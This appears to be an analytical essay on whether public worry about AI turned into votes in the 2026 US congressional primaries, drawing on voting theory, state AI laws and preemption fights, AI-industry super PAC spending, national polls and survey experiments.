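# Does public worry about AI win votes for AI regulation? The evidence from the 2026 US primaries

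## From concern to votes: the steps, the laws and the campaign groups

In the 2026 US midterm primaries, several candidates for Congress ran on their records of regulating AI companies, and political groups with money from the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars for and against candidates. Public opinion seemed to favor the pro-regulation candidates. In polling that the AI developer Anthropic (2026) cited in February, 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. Yet when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, about 1% name technology.

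The two figures can both be true. Someone can tell a pollster they want stricter rules for AI, then choose a member of Congress because of rents or immigration. Having an opinion on AI rules, giving AI priority over other issues and voting on it are separate things. Candidates who favor regulation need conversion, meaning that public concern about AI leads people to vote for them because they favor regulating it.

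### What it takes for an issue to move a vote

The standard account of how issues affect votes comes from *The American Voter* (1960), in which Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes used national surveys to explain how Americans chose presidents. They argued that an issue can influence a person's vote only if the person has a view on it, cares about it to some degree, and sees one party as closer to that view than the other. On any given issue, most people did not meet all three conditions, and most voted out of a long-standing attachment to a party. Candidates in a primary usually belong to the same party, so for AI to influence a primary vote, the voter must see one candidate as closer to their view on AI.

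All of this has to hold for the same person at the same time, so even a large majority for regulation may change few votes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of the voters in a primary want AI regulated, one in ten of those cares enough for it to affect their choice of candidate, and half of that group can tell which candidate would regulate more. That leaves 3.5% of the primary's voters. If half of them would have picked that candidate anyway, AI has changed the votes of 1.75%. Only this 1.75% are issue voters in the strict sense, meaning people whose choice would change if the candidates' positions on the issue changed. They could still matter in a close race, because if all of them would otherwise have backed the main rival, the gap between the two candidates moves by 3.5 percentage points.

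*Issue Voting* (Meier and James Campbell, 1979) sets out a longer list of conditions, and two of the additions matter for AI. First, candidates have to take different positions, because even voters who care intensely about an issue cannot choose on it when the candidates agree. Second, voters have to form their opinion on the issue before they choose a candidate. People sometimes choose a candidate first and then adopt the candidate's positions, which produces the same correlation in a survey as real issue voting.

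To separate the two, Meier and Campbell interviewed registered voters around Syracuse, New York, three times during the 1972 presidential campaign; 626 of the original 731 completed all three interviews. If issues drive votes, a person's early judgment of the candidates on the issues should predict their later vote intention better than their early vote intention predicts their later judgment. This test cannot be run on a single poll near the end of a campaign. If a pro-regulation candidate's supporters worry more about AI than other voters do in such a poll, that is weak evidence that worry turned into votes, because the candidate may have persuaded them to worry.

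Averages over a whole electorate can also hide differences in how firmly people hold their opinions. Converse (1964) argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that most people have no firm opinion on most policy questions, though many will answer when an interviewer asks. Each controversy has its own "issue public", a minority with real and stable opinions on that subject, and someone in the issue public for one question may be indifferent to another. Many of the 69% may hold their opinion on AI so lightly that they would answer differently in a month. But even with a national figure of 1%, a small issue public could decide a race if enough of its members live in the right district and turn out.

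Campaigns can also try to change an issue's salience, meaning how much people think about it, as distinct from which side they take. Because opinion on AI is already so lopsided, a pro-regulation campaign can gain the most by raising salience.

### Several worries under one name

People object to AI for different reasons. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen listed together data center construction, AI products that no one asked for, the automation of jobs and the chance that the systems will "maybe kill us all". Others worry about electricity bills or about what chatbots do to children.

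The last worry in Claypool's sentence is catastrophic risk, the risk that people lose control of an AI system or that one causes mass casualties, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. It calls for different laws from the other worries. Blocking a data center in one county does not make the next powerful model any safer, and a developer's safety plan does not lower a household's electricity bill. So a vote decided by concern about data centers is not evidence that voters will reward a candidate for working on catastrophic risk, and the same is true in reverse.

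Candidates propose several AI policies at once, which makes the effect of each on votes hard to separate. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who made AI the center of his run for Congress, proposed a tax on companies' use of AI, new protections for children and transparency rules for safety testing, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. A vote for Bores does not show which of these policies the voter wanted, or whether the voter wanted any of them.

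### How primaries work

A primary picks a party's candidate for the general election in November, but in California candidates of all parties share one primary ballot, and the top two go on to November whatever their party. Many congressional districts lean so far toward one party that its primary in effect chooses the member of Congress. One example is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan, as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) noted.

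In a midterm year, often only about one eligible voter in five takes part in the primaries, and the textbook chapter *Political Parties* describes participation as "irregular and infrequent". Many states require voters to declare a party before voting in one. Where several candidates run, the winner may need well under half the vote, so a few thousand people can decide who goes to Congress.

In November, voters who know little about the candidates can rely largely on party labels. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party and often agree on most issues. That could help an issue like AI, because a voter who ranks it fourth may still choose on it if the candidates hold the same views on the first three. It could also hurt, because the candidates may agree on AI too, and a voter who follows the race loosely may never learn where they do differ. Voters may then choose based on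 endorsements, a familiar surname or television ads.

Bawn, Cohen and colleagues go further in *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), arguing that interest groups and activists screen candidates for nomination and take advantage of lapses in voters' attention. If they are right, money from organized groups has the most effect in primaries, and primary results are a poor guide to what the public thinks about any one issue.

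### The RAISE Act, SB 53 and preemption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, deals with catastrophic risk. It requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish their plans for preventing severe harm and to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of confirming it. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bores sponsored the bill in the State Assembly, and the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to accept weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that these changes brought the bill closer to California's law.

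That law is SB 53, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by Wiener, because he considered it too broad and likely to stifle innovation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowing employees and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.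 Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act addresses job losses or electricity bills.

A federal law or order could override both state laws, which is known as preemption. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to pass such a law and failed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the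 commission has the power to do this. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president warned them not to.

A statute would be a firmer basis for preempting state laws, and the leading bill has support in both parties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, for which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but they could still protect minors and regulate businesses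 that use AI. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) ties the ban to catastrophic risk from frontier models, the subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Trahan has since changed position. In November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Who sits in Congress therefore matters a good deal. But a person who tells a pollster that AI needs regulating may have no view on whether the states or the federal government should do it.

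### Super PACs and the Fairshake model

Most of the AI money in the 2026 primaries went through super PACs. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against a candidate (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025), but it cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Two rival networks dominated the spending. Each has a super PAC for Democratic races, another for Republican races, and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which need not disclose its donors.

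The model was Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies funded for the 2024 elections. According to Sledge, it amassed a very large fund, punished candidates who favored rules the industry opposed, and rewarded allies and potential allies in both parties. CNBC puts its 2024 spending at $200 million. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency.

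None of this required voters to care about cryptocurrency, and Fairshake's ads seldom mentioned it. A super PAC can attack a candidate on any subject that works. Its spending may be aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI groups spend partly to show legislators what happens to those who push for regulation without the industry, or what help is available to those who do push for regulation. If this works, policy can shift even if no voters change their minds about AI. An AI group's victory in a primary is therefore poor evidence that worry about AI turns into votes, unless AI was the issue that moved the voters.

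### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million behind it and planned to back AI-friendly politicians in both parties, Fortune (2025) reported. Most of its money comes from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who account for $50 million, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who account for $25 million. Those figures are from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks political money from the tech industry. In April 2026 the network announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is far more than the $80.8 million Citation Needed lists for the network's super PACs. Pledges and the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, may each explain part of the gap.

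Think Big spends the network's money in Democratic races, and American Mission spends it in Republican ones. A late addition, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers. The network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain the lead in AI or slow the spread of AI's benefits. In practice it wants one set of national rules instead of different rules in each state. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that it does not oppose state laws as such and noted that it supports the RAISE Act. It supports the act with Hochul's amendments, and it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed the stronger version.

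### Public First

The Public First network started some months after Leading the Future, to counter it, though Kovacevich regards Leading the Future as itself a reply to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, founded the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Within the network, Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan.

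By the end of June 2026 the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift may go toward influencing the election of any candidate, so it is too simple to describe the network's campaign ads as Anthropic's, as commentators often do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several employees personally gave the super PACs about $3.2 million in all, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Still, a restricted gift of this size can pay for a group's other work and free unrestricted money for campaigns. Most of the remaining donors are unknown.

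Public First Action wants AI developers to be open about how they manage risks. It also wants tighter controls on AI chip exports and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Critics suspect such policies would suit Anthropic's business, but the company says they would subject firms like itself to more scrutiny. When it announced the July gift, Anthropic also said it hoped to raise the "salience" of the debate, so at least one of the network's main backers thinks a lack of attention is part of the problem.

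The two networks' stated positions are closer than their advertising suggests. Both say they want guardrails, and both want to protect children online. Vlasto calls for a national framework, and Carson told CNBC that a comprehensive federal law could properly preempt state laws. They disagree about how strong federal rules must be before they replace state laws, and few campaign ads have room to explain that. A primary voter who wants AI regulated and cares about the issue may hear both camps promise safeguards and have trouble telling which candidate is closer to their view.

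## National polls: wide support for regulation, low priority

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of adults said guardrails on AI were important. In an AP-NORC poll two weeks later, 35% said AI was among the most important issues for their vote. Both figures appear in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the September results of Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* series, 1% named technology as the country's most important problem.

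The results differ because the three pollsters asked different kinds of question, not because opinion swung that far in a few weeks. How much Americans seem to care about AI depends heavily on the kind of question.

### Questions about AI itself

Support for AI regulation is widest when pollsters ask about AI directly. In mid-May 2026, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly interviewed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 40% thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it very urgent. When voters had to say which should come first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% promoting innovation.

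NBC News also hires one polling firm from each side. Between February 27 and March 3, the firms asked 1,000 registered voters whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks or the reverse. NBC News (2026) reported that 57% thought the risks were greater and 34% the benefits. It also found that 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, a slightly worse balance than for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations.

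Polls from January to September 2026 found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In a January poll covered in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, about six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. The share of adults was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in early May, according to YouGov (2026). In AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The samples and answer options differ, so gaps of a few points mean little. Worry was already widespread before the first primaries in March, and these polls don't clearly show that it spread much further by the fall.

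Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI needs rules, which is one reason to discount these majorities. Quinnipiac's September poll asked about a trade-off, and 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. But few people expect slower development to hurt them personally. Opinion moves quickly when people would have to pay more themselves. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

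Wording also affects the results. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, an early 2026 presentation by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, 44% of respondents were optimistic when asked about "the future development" of AI, but 18% were when asked about its long-term impact on society as a whole. The many "not sure" answers to the second question may explain part of the drop, but a campaign could quote either number.

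In Blue Rose's March survey, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Mentioning AI seems to have added some worry. If so, direct questions partly create the concern they measure, and voters who hear nothing about AI during a campaign may feel less of it.

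Most of these polls come from news organizations, universities, Gallup and the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, but groups with a stake in the result also commission polls. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger safeguards, has published surveys since 2023 that show large majorities for regulation, and it chooses the questions. Blue Rose urges a populist economic message on AI in its presentation and has an interest in selling that kind of advice to Democrats. Sponsorship cannot explain the majorities for regulation, since Fox News and Quinnipiac find them too. It is a bigger problem for narrower claims, such as how many people support a particular bill after hearing its backers describe it.

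### Questions about the vote

Pollsters can measure an issue's influence on votes more directly by asking people how much it matters to their vote. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults this question on October 8–12. The economy was among the most important issues for 85% and the cost of living for 84%, followed by healthcare (69%), the war with Iran (64%) and AI (35%).

These figures add up to far more than 100% because people could choose several issues. Someone who chose AI along with four other issues may still vote entirely on grocery prices, while someone who didn't choose AI is unlikely to vote on it. The 35% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of people who would choose a candidate because of AI.

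Voters put the same issues at the top in other fall polls. In October, 84% of registered voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey.

Gallup's survey also asked about the construction of data centers, an AI-related issue. Thirty percent of registered voters rated it extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. That 30% is high for an issue that very few people name unprompted. But the rating doesn't measure whether voters support or oppose construction. A construction worker who wants a data center built and a neighbor who wants to stop it can both call the issue extremely important,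 and they may vote for opposing candidates.

### Answers in people's own words

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup then sorts the answers into categories. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The category for advancing computers and technology drew 1%, as it had in April and August. It drew less than half a percent in March, May, June and July. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults a month, so the changes in the technology category reflect only a few people's answers.

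Some answers about AI may be counted in other categories. A person who fears that AI will take their job might answer "jobs", and a person angry about a data center might answer "electricity prices". Answers of the first kind cannot add much to AI's total, because unemployment and jobs together drew only 1% in September. A larger effect from the second kind is harder to rule out, because the cost of living is such a large category.

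AI's 1% is good evidence that it is not a leading national concern, but weak evidence about whether it can affect votes. Most people answer an open-ended question with one or two problems, so almost every issue outside the top few gets a low percentage. In the same table, abortion and crime each drew 1% in September, though candidates have fought many campaigns over both. Healthcare drew 3%, yet a few weeks later 69% of adults counted it among the most important issues for their vote.

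A Pew survey from July 6–12 is more relevant to the primaries. Pew asked 3,554 adults, including 2,779 registered voters, which one issue they would most like to hear the congressional candidates in their own district talk about. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found that 29% of the registered voters gave an economic answer, and about half of those mentioned affordability or the cost of living. Government ethics and reform came next at 9%, then immigration at 7% and healthcare at 5%. Foreign policy and Trump each drew 4%, the lowest share that Pew listed. AI was not on the list, which means that fewer than 4% of registered voters named it.

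Pollsters can also read out a list of issues, but the results then depend on what is on the list. NBC's March poll asked which of nine issues was the most important facing the country. AI was not listed, and only 1% of voters volunteered any unlisted issue. This is weak evidence of how many voters would put AI first, because most people pick from what they hear. In the same poll, 26% chose "threats to democracy", while in Gallup's open question that month, the category for elections and democracy drew 2%. Some of the people who complained to Gallup about the government would presumably have chosen "threats to democracy" from a list. If NBC had listed AI, more than 1% would probably have chosen it too, but we can't tell how many more.

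### A ranking of 39 issues

In Blue Rose's early 2026 presentation, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue.

People cannot reliably put 39 issues in order, so pollsters who want a ranking that long often use a method called MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Respondents see a short list of issues and pick the most important one, and usually also the least important. They repeat this several times with other short lists. The pollster then uses a statistical model to combine everyone's choices into a score for each issue, though simple counting shows the idea.

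Suppose there are only four issues, and one voter cares most about the cost of living, then healthcare, then AI, then road repairs. The voter sees every possible list of three:

| Issues on the list | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living, healthcare, AI | Cost of living | AI |
| Cost of living, healthcare, roads | Cost of living | Roads |
| Cost of living, AI, roads | Cost of living | Roads |
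| Healthcare, AI, roads | Healthcare | Roads |

An issue gains one point each time the voter picks it as most important and loses one each time the voter picks it as least important. The cost of living scores 3, healthcare 1, AI −1 and roads −3. The scores match the voter's order of importance, even though the voter never had to rank all four at once. People also can't call everything important, as they can when they rate issues one at a time.

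An average score can hide the voters who matter most to a pro-regulation candidate. If everyone in an electorate ranks AI third of the four issues, its average score is −1. The average is also −1 in an electorate where a third of voters rank AI first, for a score of 3, and the other two-thirds rank it last, for a score of −3. Only the second electorate has a large group that might choose a candidate because of AI. Converse called such a group an issue public, and AI's national rank of 29th does not show whether it has one.

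The rank also depends on how the pollster divides up the other issues. If inflation, wages, rent and taxes are listed separately, AI can rank several places lower than it would if they were grouped as "the economy", as many people think of them. An issue near the bottom of a list also has more room to climb than one near the top. The rise is still the most encouraging result in these polls for candidates who want to run on AI, because most of the majority who worried about AI did not treat it as a priority. But the rise came before nearly all of the primaries, and AP-NORC's 35% in October doesn't show whether it continued, because that figure comes from a different type of question.

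### How one person can give all these answers

A voter can consistently support AI regulation while giving other issues higher priority. For example, she might think AI is moving too fast, want the federal government to regulate it urgently, and count it among the issues that matter to her vote, along with healthcare and the cost of living. If her rent has just gone up, she might still name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem and want the candidates in her district to talk about that. If everyone answered this way, polls would show near-unanimous support for regulation, and Gallup's technology category would be at zero.

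Whether AI changes someone's vote depends on which candidates are running, so no issue poll can measure the share of people whose vote it would change. Pollsters ask about issues one at a time or against each other, but in an election people choose between candidates who each hold many positions.

Midterm primary voters also tend to be older than the national samples, which cover all adults or all registered voters. In Fox's May poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over thought federal action on AI rules was urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. If the same pattern holds among people who turn out, primary voters may want regulation somewhat more than the country as a whole, but that would not make them more likely to rank AI as their top issue.

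Low expectations may also make AI regulation a lower priority for voters. In Fox's January poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Someone who wants rules but doubts that Washington can write good ones has less reason to choose a member of Congress on that basis. Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In May, 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. The figure for state governments matters for the dispute over preemption because many people who want AI regulated do not see it as mainly a job for the states. A candidate whose main achievement is a state law has to explain why that law matters.

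### Jobs, bills and loss of control

Jobs come up more consistently in these polls than any other specific worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. Yet in Fox's poll, young voters were the least likely to call regulation urgent. They may not see regulation as the remedy, or may have less faith in it.

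People worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. In Blue Rose's March survey, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer openings because of AI, and the same share was concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers. Fewer, 56%, were concerned about a job loss in their own family within a year. Gallup found in September that 27% of employed people worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Despite that large increase, nearly three-quarters of workers don't have this fear, and worry about one's own livelihood is the kind most likely to compete with worry about rent and grocery bills.

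Electricity can rank above jobs as a concern when a poll lists it as an option. In the Politico poll, 29% picked higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% picked the risk of blackouts and 21% picked job losses. In the same poll, 37% supported a new data center and 28% opposed one. In Quinnipiac's later poll, in September, only 21% supported an AI data center in their community and 72% opposed one. Opinion may have hardened between the two polls. The wording may also have contributed, because Quinnipiac's question mentioned AI, and Blue Rose's results suggest that this alone can make people more negative.

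Public opinion on catastrophic risk is harder to measure because people have to imagine something that has not happened. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Blue Rose asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, 69% expected it to be mostly harmful to people and 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial.

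Both results suggest that most people no longer find the subject absurd, but they do not show that most people have a developed fear of catastrophe. "Human control" might mean keeping a superintelligent system from escaping, or having a person check an insurance claim or sit behind the wheel of a truck. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his top concern about AI was job losses, including the loss of his own job to self-driving trucks. For someone in his position, demanding human control of AI could mean demanding protection for workers.

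Not all of these worries are reasons to support the RAISE Act or SB 53. Blue Rose argues that discussions of AI regulation overlook what voters want to know, which is who will look out for them in an economy they already consider rigged. Its evidence is mixed. In one question, 58% preferred help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and 20% preferred incentives for innovation. But the firm described the second option as letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", and few people will choose that. It is sounder to say that concern about work is broad and easy to explain, and that a candidate who talks only about safety plans and incident reports leaves much of it unaddressed.

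Privacy, another common worry, does not fit neatly into either kind of campaign. A June report, Pew Research Center (2026), found that majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

### Party differences and the missing party advantage

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to the basic questions. In Fox's May poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation. Similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that human control, protecting workers and innovation should be priorities. The parties disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. In Fox's poll, six in ten Democrats also wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

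The partisan gap over the speed of AI may be growing. In a YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. By then President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. Meier and Campbell tried to detect this process, in which people adopt the positions of a politician they already support. Two polls by different organizations cannot establish that it happened here, because differences in wording and sampling could produce part of the gap. Most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast in September.

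Neither party has turned this worry into a reputation for handling AI well. The results again depend on the answer options:

| Poll | Democrats better | Republicans better | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 33% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | – |
| Pew, July (agree with party on AI policy) | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 39% |

In the April Fox News (2026) poll, nearly every voter picked a party, and the Democratic lead was within the margin of error. In the polls that let people reject both parties, each party got at most half as much support as in the Fox poll. NBC also let voters rate the parties about the same, and 24% did.

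Pew asked about 12 policy areas in July, and AI was the only one on which a majority agreed with neither party. The budget deficit was next, at 33%. In NBC's poll, 33% thought neither party would do a good job on AI, compared with 17% on healthcare and 12% on the economy. In September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but Democrats had gained little from this.

Worry about AI is hard to turn into general-election votes because neither party has an advantage on the issue. *The American Voter* holds that an issue can affect people's votes only if they see one party as closer to their view. On AI, about half of adults see neither party as close, so the party label on the ballot gives little guidance to a voter who wants stricter rules.

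Primary candidates share a party label, so one of them can try to stand out by claiming an issue that no party owns. NBC asked people who would vote in a primary what mattered most in choosing a candidate for Congress. Among Democrats, 56% wanted the candidate closest to their own views on the issues, and 42% wanted the one with the best chance of winning in November. Among Republicans, the split was 70% to 27%. So a candidate with a record on AI faces a more receptive audience in a primary than AI's rank in national polls suggests, if voters learn about the record and it matters more to them than the candidates' other differences. A Democrat also has to satisfy the large minority who care more about winning than about issues.

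## Experiments on whether an AI position moves votes

In late November 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked voters directly whether a politician's position on AI would change their vote. For its *National AI Toplines*, an online poll of 2,257 likely voters, it told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main backers of a bill to stop states from regulating AI, then asked how they would react if their own Democratic member of Congress supported it. Half said they would be more likely to support a challenger in the next Democratic primary, 28% said less likely, and 22% were not sure.

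Survey questions about whether an issue would change someone's vote tend to exaggerate its effect. If half of Democrats really would move toward a challenger over preemption, few Democratic members could safely support it.

### Why people misreport what would change their vote

*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock 2021) explains that people asked how their opinion has changed often report the opinion itself. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. Few of them can have liked Moore better because of the allegations. They were probably saying that they supported him anyway.

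In the Demand Progress poll, 52% of all likely voters thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they should not. Asked whether a member's support for blocking state laws would affect their vote, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for the member and 30% said more likely. The two splits are so close that many people may have answered the question about their vote by repeating their view of preemption.

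The wording added to the problem. Respondents could answer "more likely", "less likely" or "not sure", but not "no difference", so a Democrat who disliked preemption but would never choose a candidate over it had no accurate answer. The question about a primary challenger also mentioned Trump, and part of the reaction was probably to him. In addition, 28% of Democrats said a member's support for a Trump-backed bill would make them less likely to support a challenger, which is hard to explain. Some of them may have been expressing loyalty to their own representative.

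Graham and Coppock compared asking people directly whether information changed their support for a candidate with measuring the change in an experiment. In one test, the two methods gave different results about which party's voters reacted to a colleague's accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, some people read a description of Cornish that included the accusation and others read it without. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, few of whom were likely to vote for a Republican in any case, but it lowered support among Republicans by two points on a seven-point scale.

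Across ten such tests, with Democrats and Republicans counted separately, answers to the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 comparisons. Some of the groups contained only a few dozen people, and when the true effect is close to zero, its measured direction is largely chance. Even so, a campaign cannot use a method this unreliable to estimate how many votes a position on AI would win.

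### Random assignment

The effect of learning that a member of Congress supports preemption is the difference between how a voter responds to the member with that information and how the same voter would respond without it. Nobody can observe both responses, so an experiment estimates the average difference instead. Researchers divide people into two groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average in party, age and everything else, including traits that nobody measured.

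Suppose one group reads a short description of a Democratic member, and 60% say they would vote for the member in a primary. The other group reads the same description with a line added about the member's support for preemption, and 55% say they would. Adding the position lowered the member's vote share by about five percentage points. The experiment measures this effect without asking people to predict their reactions or explain their choices.

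Toscano and Stone (2026) applied part of this design to AI in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly warned against preemption. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in six states. Each respondent considered one hypothetical candidate for the 2026 election, with a randomly assigned party and position. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers.

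Voters favored liability for harm to children whether the candidate supporting it was a Democrat or a Republican. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among voters who lean Republican, but it did not hurt them in the other states. This matters for primaries because the Republican primary often decides who represents a district in those 17 states.

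However, Toscano and Stone asked whether the position would make people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the answers, but people were still guessing how they would behave. If respondents were actually rating the policies themselves, the experiment shows that liability is more popular than preemption, which an ordinary poll could also show. Respondents also knew only the candidate's party and one position on AI, so no other issue competed for their attention. Toscano and Stone advise treating reports of vote-shifting with some skepticism.

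### Blue Rose's video tests

Blue Rose Research, the Democratic polling firm that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, measures support for a candidate after people have seen a message. Its *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) reports a May 2026 test of 21 messages on 5,474 people. If each person had seen only one message, about 260 people would have seen each. Groups of that size are too small to distinguish a message that wins over 2% of viewers from one that wins over nobody. Combining many tests makes it easier to compare whole topics.

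For its presentation on AI, Blue Rose Research pooled experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026. The firm compared support for Democrats among respondents who watched a video and those who did not. Videos that combined AI with economic populism raised that support more than videos on other topics did.

The firm's sample script begins with the claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that large corporations want to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then presents an "American Stability Plan", which would give anyone who loses a job to AI a new one and protect their income up to $250,000. The plan would also guarantee families healthcare without premiums and ensure that people willing to work don't lose their homes. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it all. The script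 describes the plan's opponents as working "for the bots" and its supporters as working for the voter.

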